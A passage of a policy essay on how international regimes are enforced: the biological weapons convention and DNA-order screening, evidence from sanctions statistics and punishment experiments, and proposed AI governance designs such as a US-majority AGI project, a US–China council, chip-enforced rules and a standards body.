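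| United States | The special conference; verification of the core bans only | A commitment to "legally binding" measures; money from donors outside the membership |
| China | A binding protocol; recognition of biosecurity guidelines named after Tianjin | Any weaker wording than "acknowledge" for those guidelines |

The special conference would have created the two new bodies in 2025. Russia blocked the conference in December 2024 by disputing whether the working group's mandate allowed it, and 39 states, including the United States, published a paper disagreeing. Since 2023, Russia has also kept the treaty's annual meetings from discussing anything but procedure because it objects to the role of observers. At the December 2025 meeting, about a dozen delegations spoke on the dispute and none openly took Russia's side, but the meeting closed on the first of its three planned days.

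Three months earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system. Russia called the idea "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) thought that other members should take advantage of the change in tone, though no expert expected AI to solve verification alone. But the United States submitted no paper to the working group. It held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where officials talked at length about AI but hardly mentioned verification, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

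By February 2026 the members had agreed that the next Review Conference, due in 2027, should set up a group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should cover. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted to limit verification to the bans on developing and keeping the weapons. Some other members wanted it to also cover the treaty's promise to share technology, which could mean examining rich countries' export controls.

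In August the United States objected to letting the new assistance fund take money from non-member donors such as the EU. The Netherlands replied that without EU money it probably would not contribute either (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). A leading state's objection thus made it harder for others to share the cost.

By the end of that session, members had provisionally accepted 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no member has to honour any part of the text unless all of them accept the whole. The unsettled points included sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting and how far the new bodies would need consensus. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode. The last session is due from 7 to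 11 December 2026, and even if it succeeds, members will have agreed only to keep discussing verification.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA already enforce some limits outside the treaty. Laboratories can order particular pieces of DNA from specialist suppliers, many of which compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2009 leading firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to apply a common standard. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of world capacity.

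Screening is a form of supplier leverage, but it costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut the others.

Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. American rules written in 2024 were tied to federal research funding, much as NIH's guidelines had been. Scientists who received that funding were to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 the White House order on dangerous research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, but the deadline passed without new ones. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed a compulsory system in December 2025. At the end of 2025, neither American federal law nor EU law required every supplier to screen every order, though exporters needed licences to send some genetic material abroad.

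The gap therefore consists of suppliers outside the consortium, customers without public funding, and laboratories that make DNA on their own machines. The United States or the EU could close part of it alone by requiring any company that sells in its market to screen all orders, wherever the customer is. Most large suppliers would probably comply, since they already screen and could not afford to lose either market. The requirement would not cover a small firm that sold only elsewhere.

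### Lack of leadership or the difficulty of biology

One common explanation for the Convention's weakness is that no great power has led its enforcement since at least 2001, when the United States rejected the protocol. The other is that biology is too hard to verify, whoever leads. Living organisms multiply and die, so inspectors cannot account for them as they do for nuclear material, and the same equipment can make medicines or weapons. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

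Iraq is the best test so far of inspections for biological weapons, because after the Gulf War the great powers agreed on inspections and the inspectors had wide legal access. For years they visited Iraq's main biological weapons plant, which Iraq said made animal feed. In early 1995 they found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing microbes than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents. In August, after a senior official defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons.

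So inspectors with strong backing can find a large hidden programme, though in Iraq it took them four years. They had much more trouble showing that the programme had ended. Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons in 1991, but it had kept few records, and the United States went to war in 2003 partly over mobile germ laboratories that did not exist. Innocence seems especially hard to prove in biology. An ordinary member of the treaty would also never accept the access that Iraq had to grant after losing a war.

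The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but comparing it with the biological weapons ban can't tell us whether politics or science explains why the ban has none. The two treaties involved the same great powers, and chemical plants also make goods with both peaceful and military uses. But the American chemical industry supported its treaty, whereas the drug industry opposed routine visits, and chemicals are easier to measure than microbes.

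Trial inspections could test whether American leadership would have rescued the protocol. Governments could set up ordinary laboratories, have some of them simulate forbidden work, and send in inspectors who did not know which were which. If inspectors with the access proposed in 2001 did little better than guessing, American leadership would not have been enough. If they found most of the simulated violations and rarely accused an innocent laboratory, the obstacle would be mainly political. The United States could also run a political test by agreeing to binding investigations by majority vote. If Russia, China and Iran then accepted them too, American refusal was the main obstacle. If they raised new objections, American refusal had been hiding their own opposition.

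The members have failed for four years to create a science panel and an assistance fund, in large part because they decide by consensus. Most members support both bodies, so a two-thirds vote would probably have created them already, and the failure is not simply due to the lack of a leader. The difficulty of verifying biology doesn't explain it either, since neither body has to verify anything. A science panel could do useful work without Russia's cooperation, but an inspection of Russia's military laboratories would need that cooperation however the members voted.

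## What statistics, experiments and surveys show

We cannot know how the germ-weapons ban would have fared if the United States had backed the 2001 protocol, and one treaty is too little evidence to separate the effect of leadership from the difficulty of policing biology. Some researchers have therefore compared many countries over several decades. Others have given groups a similar problem in a laboratory or a village and changed one feature of it at a time, or have surveyed officials and citizens about international bodies. The statistics cover real governments, but these were not assigned to treaties or alliances at random. Experiments allow random assignment, but most of the subjects were students playing for small sums.

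### Why a successful threat is hard to see

American sanctions stopped nuclear weapons programmes that had already begun in only three of 22 cases, according to a 2018 book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) review in *Roundtable XI-9*. Miller thinks this figure is weak evidence of whether sanctions work.

To see why, suppose that 20 governments want a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade, aid or troops, and five do not. If none of them expects sanctions, all 20 start a programme. The United States then imposes sanctions, and ten of the dependent states give up. The other five dependent states get their bombs before sanctions can stop them, and the five that don't depend on the United States carry on. Sanctions have worked in half of the cases, and ten programmes survive. Now suppose that all 20 believe the threat of sanctions from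 the outset. The 15 dependent states never start. The United States imposes sanctions only on the other five, which can withstand them and carry on. The success rate of sanctions is now zero instead of 50 percent, even though five programmes survive instead of ten.

This is a selection effect, because researchers see sanctions imposed only where the threat of them has already failed. A better test includes the countries that never started a nuclear programme. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) used a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s Congress wrote penalties into law, which made the threat much more credible. Miller found that states that relied on the United States became less likely to start a programme after that, as would be expected if the threat worked. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), attributes most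 of the decline in new programmes to this deterrent. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

The main weakness is that several things that might have discouraged a nuclear programme arrived at almost the same time. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate in the middle of the decade. Miller controlled for whether each country had ratified the NPT, and the pattern held. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the book's reviewers, still suspects that a variable marking the years after 1976 captures some of the treaty's effect. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, makes a similar point about the exporters. A change that affected every country equally would not explain why dependence on Washington began to matter, but export controls may well have been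 hardest on the countries that bought from the United States and its allies.

Miller's argument also implies that imposed sanctions should succeed when a government has misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the threat of sanctions was credible. Iraq and Iran expected American sanctions but faced much broader ones. The Iraqi and Iranian cases fit the view that agreement among the great powers matters more than the leadership of one.

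The reviewer Andrew Coe was less convinced by Miller's claim that rewards work worse than sanctions. He points out that France and Pakistan expected American benefits whether or not they gave up the bomb, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. A threat would also fail if the target expected to be punished either way. Miller nearly made the same point in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security. He added Libya to the cases in which the United States had punished restraint, because Washington backed the 2011 air campaign that overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, eight years after he had given up his weapons programmes. He proposed giving Congress a vote to disapprove such deals at the start, to make them harder for the next president to drop.

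This is the best statistical support for the view that a leading state helps, but it applies only to leadership over states that depend on the leader. The same figures imply that the threat had little effect on states outside the American sphere, which are the ones that have sought the bomb since. Bell (2023) traces American success to military, economic and civilian nuclear power, and a country that needs no military, economic or nuclear help from Washington has little to lose.

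### What signing the treaty changed

Members of the NPT seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members do. But governments choose whether to join, and one that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up little by promising not to build them, so nearly all members could comply even if the treaty had no effect. Statisticians disagree about how much of the difference the treaty caused. Of 13 studies that Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

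Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports their main result in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it, a nearly sixfold difference.

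A comparison like this can only match countries on what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb will try to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any method can settle the question, because a proper test would require seeing how the same history would have gone without the treaty. There have also been few weapons programmes, and their start and end dates are uncertain, so recoding a handful of them can change a result.

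Even if the estimate is right, it combines the effects of inspections, technical help, and a clear promise that strong states can hold members to, and nobody has separated these effects. The estimate is evidence that the regime as a whole restrained some governments, but much weaker evidence that a leading state did so or that the regime would have failed without one.

### Suppliers and superpowers

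A government that wants nuclear weapons usually needs to buy something abroad. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that the spread of these weapons depends on how hard suppliers compete. When many countries sell reactors and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, a buyer can use competing offers to get looser conditions and a lower price. India did this in the 1950s, taking bids from both sides in the Cold War and from rival Western allies. The great powers can stop such bidding by organising the sellers into a cartel, which is easiest with only one great power and hardest with several hostile ones.

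To test this, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from 20 archives. She then grouped the years since 1945 by the state of great-power relations.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Average years per new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 4.3 |
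| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 24 |

South Africa also gave up its bombs in the last period. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the main exporters began to cooperate in 1975, and the few later sales came with strict safeguards.

Gheorghe's theory fits the data well, but the data cover only ten countries and three periods, and there is no way to hold other factors constant. One of the first seven countries is the United States, which built its bomb before there was a market to control. The second period, which Gheorghe treats as one of relaxed relations, includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the arms build-up of the early 1980s, yet the superpowers cooperated over nuclear exports throughout. Either relations were less relaxed than she claims, or rivals can keep up a narrow agreement while they quarrel about nearly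 everything else. The second reading would be encouraging for regimes that need rivals to cooperate, but awkward for her theory.

Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two other explanations. The treaties and export rules may have matured with time, or suppliers may have learned from India's test what was dangerous to sell. He thinks the coming years could distinguish these explanations from Gheorghe's, because only her theory predicts a sharp rise in proliferation as American dominance fades. She dates the start of that decline to about 2014. No new state is known to have built a bomb since, but Early would allow ten to 20 years from 2020 before judging. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* already warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime relied on.

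Gheorghe's work also has an implication for voting that she doesn't emphasise. In the cartel she describes, any member can block a sensitive sale by objecting, so the veto strengthens enforcement, as it could under snapback. But when members must agree on how to punish a rule-breaker, a veto protects the offender. Founders who make prohibition the default need a tie-breaker less often than founders who require a vote on each refusal.

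*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that rival superpowers enforce the same rule because both gain from a bargain in which each restrains its own allies. Suppose that when a superpower lets an ally have the bomb, it gains 2 and its rival loses 3. Each is tempted to allow it, but if both do, each gains 2 and loses 3, and ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. President Kennedy saw this danger when he worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb.

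That bargain is sustainable only if most other countries comply voluntarily, because coercing everyone would take too many resources. Coe and Vaynman built a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or to keep it, and the reactions fitted the model. After the mid-1960s the United States opposed the spread of the bomb to any state, including its friends. But the data can't show what would have happened if the superpowers had done nothing, so the conclusion that collusion greatly reduced proliferation still depends on the model. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objected that the paper underrates two other motives: the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear strength, and it feared a West German bomb.

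If Coe and Vaynman are right, the two superpowers led the nuclear nonproliferation regime together, with no one above them to settle disputes. Neither could have outvoted the other, but they didn't need to while the bargain suited both.

Kaplow (2014) expected a regime's other members to judge it by its track record, since there is less point in keeping a promise that others are breaking. Data on violations of nuclear rules strongly supported this. Past and new violations may share a cause, such as a worsening regional rivalry. Still, the finding suggests that ignoring a breach makes the next one more likely, a harm that the simple public-goods model leaves out.

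### Majorities, unanimity and output

Researchers have done more to describe voting rules than to measure their effects. In *Balancing Design Objectives* (2015), Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton classified the rules of more than 200 intergovernmental organisations founded since the Second World War as unanimity, majority voting or weighted voting. They argue that founders balance three aims: keeping control, getting members to comply, and letting the organisation respond to events. Unanimity helps with control and compliance but makes it harder for the organisation to respond to events.

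These data show which voting rules founders chose, so using them to compare results would again introduce selection bias. States that already agree can adopt unanimity with little risk of deadlock, while those that disagree will often refuse majority voting on anything important. A body that votes by majority could therefore look effective only because its founders gave it easy issues to decide.

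*Decision-Making in International Organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly the output of decisions grew in 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. Output grew faster under majority rules, especially in organisations that also gave outside groups access. This supports the claim that divided bodies act more often when a majority can decide, but it doesn't show that their decisions are enforced. The IAEA Board's resolutions on Iran would count as output by this measure, although inspectors are still shut out.

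Laboratory evidence supports this. In *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining*, Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg (2013) had groups of three divide a sum of money that shrank each time they rejected a proposal. Groups that needed unanimity rejected more proposals than groups that decided by majority, and lost more money to delay, because people who could not be outvoted held out for better terms. Unlike a great power, a player who lost a vote could not defy the result.

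### Games with one enforcer or many

The usual starting point for experiments on enforcement is *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002). They put 240 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. Students could keep their units or put some or all of them into a shared project. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor got back only 0.4. If all four contributed everything, each finished the round with 32 units, but a student who kept all 20 while the other three contributed everything would finish with 44.

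In half of the rounds the students could also see what the others had given and pay to punish them. Each unit a student spent took three from the target. No two students met more than once, so punishers could not benefit later if a free rider began to contribute. Even so, 84 percent of the students punished at least once. In the final round without punishment, 59 percent of students contributed nothing, while in the final round with punishment, 78 percent contributed at least 15 of their 20 units.

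Rational, self-interested members would not have punished anyone, so the result is strong evidence against the assumption that only a member with a large private stake will pay to enforce a rule. Punishment does not necessarily make groups richer, because it destroys money and in short games can use up the gains from cooperation. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) extended the game to 50 rounds and found that groups able to punish did come out ahead. By the later rounds, members rarely had to punish because everyone knew they could. The best-behaved groups therefore had few punishments to observe, which is the same pattern Miller describes for sanctions.

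*Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt, 2009) compared groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one designated member could. Contributions were equally high in both, but the groups with one punisher made more money, presumably because fewer people paid to punish the same offence.

A great power differs from other states in strength, not in having permission to act, so a designated punisher is an imperfect model of one. In the closer case tested in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) let everyone punish but allowed some players to do more damage at the same cost, while keeping the average strength in each group the same. Unequal groups cooperated as much as equal ones and earned as much overall. Strong members punished more than weak ones, contributed about as much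 and earned more. This is nearly the reverse of Olson's exploitation of the great by the small, although his large state was large because it gained more from the public good, whereas these strong players differed only in how effectively they could punish.

Inequality did help in a third design, reported in Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Individual Heterogeneity and Costly Punishment* (2013). One member could punish a wrongdoer alone, so each preferred that someone else pay to do it. When the cost of punishing differed between members, they left it, without discussion, to the strongest member, who could punish at the lowest cost, and enforcement became more effective and cheaper. Members with equal costs had no such cue about who should act. The result fits the fear that two equally strong states may each wait for the other.

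Across these designs, one strong enforcer was about as effective as many equal ones at getting people to contribute, and in two of the three it did so at lower cost. None of the results shows that a single enforcer is necessary, since groups of equals also got their members to contribute in every study in which they could punish.

### When the target can hit back

These results depend on the target of a punishment being unable to retaliate, which an experimenter can guarantee and an inspector cannot. In the Zurich experiment, targets lost three units and could not respond. When Nikos Nikiforakis let targets strike back in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), they did so about a quarter of the time. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups ended up poorer than groups with no punishment. A state that can retaliate against its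 enforcers is in the same position as Nikiforakis's targets, and the strongest states are best able to retaliate.

The students also knew exactly how much each person had contributed. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) made this information less accurate in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*. Participants kept punishing people who might have done nothing wrong. When the reports contained more than a little error, punishment no longer produced high contributions, and the group would have been better off without it. The invasion of Iraq over weapons it no longer had is a parallel, but the lesson applies even more widely in biology, where innocence is so hard to establish. A strong enforcer needs good verification at least as much as a weak one does, because its mistakes do more damage.

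Results from one country do not always hold in another. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with more than 1,100 people in 16 groups around the world. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, people often punished those who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment, and allowing punishment did little to increase cooperation.

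### Does it matter who chose the enforcer?

*Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman, 2011) studied legitimacy among 1,543 Ugandan farmers in 50 producer cooperatives. The farmers played a similar game, in which a monitor could punish members who gave too little. Some groups elected their monitor, and others had one chosen by lottery. Farmers contributed more under an elected monitor, although both kinds of monitor had the same powers. Farmers' behavior in the game also corresponded to how they treated their own cooperatives, which suggests that the game was realistic.

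An election can make people respect the job more, but it can also put a more respected person in it, so part of the difference may come from who won. The comparison is also milder than the one that matters here, because a lottery is at least impartial, while great powers have usually appointed themselves. No experiment on this list tested a monitor who took the post by force or who was also the group's worst offender.

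Surveys support the idea that procedure matters, but results matter too. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) showed people in four countries descriptions of international bodies, randomly varying what the descriptions said about how each body made decisions and what it achieved. Both affected how legitimate people thought the body was. Fewer features made a difference in security and climate policy than in economic policy. So a regime with unequal votes might win back some approval by working well, and equal votes might not keep a regime from losing approval if it does nothing.

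Citizens' opinions are a poor guide to what negotiators will accept. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen surveyed citizens and leading figures in politics and society in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and found that the leading figures had noticeably more confidence in international organisations. Approval of a rule also doesn't show whether a government will comply with it. Survey respondents face no consequences for calling a voting rule unfair, and a government that disliked the rule might still obey it if it sold most of its exports to the states that won the vote.

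### From students to governments

Both the statistics and the games show that expected punishment restrains people and states, and that most of the effect comes before anyone is punished. The states Kaplow studied and the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments also cooperated more when others did.

In the games, the main obstacle is the cost of punishing, and making one member strong overcomes it. In Gheorghe's data and in Coe and Vaynman's, the main obstacle is instead that more than one state is strong, and each has friends to protect. Experimenters have mostly studied one strong member among weak ones. An experiment that modeled the Security Council more closely would have two strong players, each of whom gained when its own partners escaped punishment, and would let the group vote on whether to act. It would be cheap to run and would test the tie-breaking thesis more directly than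 anything described here.

*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, 2014) tested whether officials think like students by comparing 509 university students with 92 people who had experience of American policymaking. Both groups answered questions about hypothetical trade treaties and played games that measured patience and strategic reasoning. Adding enforcement to a treaty made people more willing to ratify it, and a person's skill at anticipating others' moves had about twice as large an effect. The patterns were similar in the two groups, so students are tolerable stand-ins for individual negotiators, at least on trade. They are less suitable stand-ins for a cabinet that has an army, an upcoming election and an ally to protect.

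## Who would decide and enforce in proposed AI regimes

AI has two strong states, whereas most of the experiments had one. The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If votes followed these shares, the United States could pass any motion alone, even under a two-thirds rule. If the two leaders each had a veto, neither could pass anything the other opposed. Designers of AI regimes have to find a voting rule between these extremes or do without votes. They also have to decide who would punish a violator, which is harder when the violator may be one of the two leaders.

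| Design | Who decides | If members are deadlocked | Who makes a violator pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project with an American majority | The United States on most matters; two thirds of votes and of founders on major ones | Nothing changes | Members, by refusing AI trade |
| US–China council | Both, by consensus | The limits on training stay as they are | Any member, by sanctions or, in the last resort, force |
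| Rules built into chips | All of a few named states, or a supermajority | The old rules continue if enough states extend them; otherwise the chips shut down | The chips themselves |
| Non-proliferation club | Each great power for itself | No common action | The great powers |
| Standards body | Its members | The old standards stay | Importers and exporters |

### A joint project with an American majority

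In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that allied governments develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making AI chips. Members would promise not to train the most powerful models outside the project.

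Shareholders would have votes in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that follow the rules 10 percent. Other investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Most decisions would require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI and when to release a model, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

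If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly 15 percent more for a major decision. The other founders together would have just enough, so if one refused, the United States would need votes from elsewhere. But the unsold 23 percent carries no votes until countries buy it, and companies that buy shares never get votes. Until a country buys in, the United States' 52 percent would be at least 67.5 percent of the votes in use, more than the two thirds required. Its only restraint would then be the founders' condition, which requires six of the nine to agree, so any four could block a decision. MacAskill's draft treaty omits this condition, perhaps by oversight, although it is the more important half of the rule.

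A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it neither attacked the members nor trained very large models without permission. It would get access to the project's AI and a share of the profits, while the members would cut off all AI-related trade with other non-member countries. The draft treaty classifies enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty on itself.

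MacAskill relies on physical safeguards against the United States. Half of the computing capacity would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the working AI. Each founder would hold a part, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the whole. If any founder could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand could halt a project that the United States mostly paid for. Otherwise, the founders would have to organise against a country with half of the machines on its own soil.

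China could join, but MacAskill presumes that Washington would not accept it as a founder, and this exclusion is the plan's weakest point. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

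### What Intelsat did and did not have to enforce

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. Intelsat allocated votes by expected telephone traffic, including long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii and Guam. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States therefore began with 60.1 percent of the vote. Its share fell as more countries joined, but the rules kept it from going below 50.5 percent.

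The rule requiring the Americans to find another 12.5 percent of the votes covered fourteen kinds of important decision. After 60 days the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, but only for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Even then, the Americans needed allies, such as Canada, Australia and Japan, which together held exactly 8.5 percent. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

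MacAskill's plan has no such time limit, so four founders could block a major decision indefinitely. That may be good when the decision is whether to release a model, because the model stays unreleased during a deadlock. But a deadlock over enforcement leaves the violator unpunished. A voting threshold that fell over time would therefore make more sense for penalties than for releases.

Intelsat's first voting rule was temporary. The United States had agreed to renegotiate it later in order to get a quick deal, and from 1973 the members capped its share of the vote at 40 percent. MacAskill would likewise have the founders replace his arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But while leading a satellite network did not make the United States much harder to bargain with, a country that had controlled AGI for five years might see no reason to give its partners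 more votes.

Intelsat is an even weaker precedent for enforcement, because it never had to stop a great power from doing anything. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival network in 1971, which remained small. MacAskill's regime, by contrast, is supposed to prevent a rival AGI project.

### A council of two rivals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because they expect catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require permission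 for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a monitored site.

The treaty's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. If they disagreed about changing a limit, the existing one would stand. A technical body would run the system daily, and its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. That change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either country could end it by withholding approval.

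Each monitored training run is prohibited unless an American and a Chinese inspector both approve it in writing. Either inspector can therefore block a run, and this veto strengthens the rule, as the veto did in the suppliers' cartel that Gheorghe described.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would permit a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the limit was set. The treaty restricts research to slow this decline. If the decline continued anyway, either country could in effect loosen the treaty by vetoing a tighter limit.

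The draft lets the council add members, but under consensus each new member adds a veto. If each member independently had an 80 percent chance of supporting a good proposal, a council of two would pass it 64 percent of the time and a council of five only 33 percent. Majority voting among three members would break deadlocks between the two rivals, but each rival would have to accept that the other two members could outvote it.

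Under the proposal in MIRI's *Summary*, any member with credible evidence of a violation could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets or refuse visas without the council's approval. If nothing else worked, it could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities, and the council would review afterwards whether they had been necessary and proportionate. A deadlock in the council therefore could not protect a violator. But nobody else would check the evidence before an attack, and the member could be wrong, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

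These powers would be most useful against smaller states. If either the United States or China caught the other cheating, an attack would risk nuclear war, so it would be more likely to respond by resuming training itself. The council must also approve short-notice inspections of suspect sites. Read literally, the draft would let an accused council member block them, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can when the accusation concerns germ weapons. Each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the treaty directs it to use.

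### Rules that the chips enforce

If AI hardware could block violations, there would be fewer to punish. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", imagine that every advanced AI chip comes with a tamper-resistant processor. The processor would apply a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and governments would change the rules by signing an update with secret digital keys.

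In the basic version, a few major states or blocs are named as approvers and all of them must sign, so each has a veto. The approver least worried about a risk then sets the level of caution for everyone. The alternative is a supermajority, for example 10 of 15 votes. A state with fewer than six votes could be outvoted, and the others might write a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in that state. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. They also think some might accept a supermajority as protection against any single state that became too powerful.

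Updates would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid one would shut down. One approver could then extract concessions by refusing to sign, so the design lets a smaller number of approvers extend the old rules. That number is hard to choose. If two of three approvers must sign an extension, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown. If one signature is enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Losing a vote would do a state less harm if expired chips fell back to a basic setting that allowed ordinary computing but no large training runs. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

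The rules would be self-enforcing only on chips that had the processor and had not been sabotaged. If a cheat slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production and inspectors thoroughly tested one in every thousand finished chips, there would be a 37 percent chance that they tested none of the doctored ones. Strong states would have less enforcement to do, but it would still include the most dangerous part, because someone would have to search for unregistered chips and retaliate against whoever made them.

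### Clubs and market access

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three international approaches. In one, a non-proliferation regime, a few great powers keep advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for its use and share some of the benefits. This requires relatively little inspection, because it is easier to monitor goods crossing a border than how people use them. Great powers also like that it protects their lead. But they remain free to race one another, and they have reasons to neglect the regime, such as wanting to supply their allies. It works best if the danger stops growing as the technology advances. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads added little. If each new AI model brings a larger advantage and a larger risk, the great powers could keep racing until something went badly wrong.

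The second approach, verified limits, would bind the great powers too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Governments gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones as a substitute, and the United States left the treaty on missile defence once such defences began to look workable. The third approach is an international monopoly, such as MacAskill's project. It would require less inspection because nobody else would have the machines, but a state that captured the monopoly would have enormous power. One suggested safeguard is to put the machines where any major power could easily destroy them. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

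Robert Trager, one of its three authors, has since proposed a quicker option in a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December (Trager 2026). He sees little hope for now of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI, and suggests a standards body that governments could set up at a summit within months. It would assess countries instead of inspecting companies, and certify those whose laws met its standards, for example by requiring outside safety tests. Members would refuse to trade AI technology with the rest. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print chips, South Korea could withhold memory, and importers could turn away AI services whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries.

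Trager's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration and has no inspectors in banks. It publicly lists countries with weak laws, and banks then avoid them. About 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards, but this is poor evidence that such a body can do without a leading state. Banks obey largely because they could otherwise face huge fines and lose the relationships they need to handle dollars, and the United States controls access to dollars. The Task Force also decides by consensus. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist the country, although Ukraine had asked it to.

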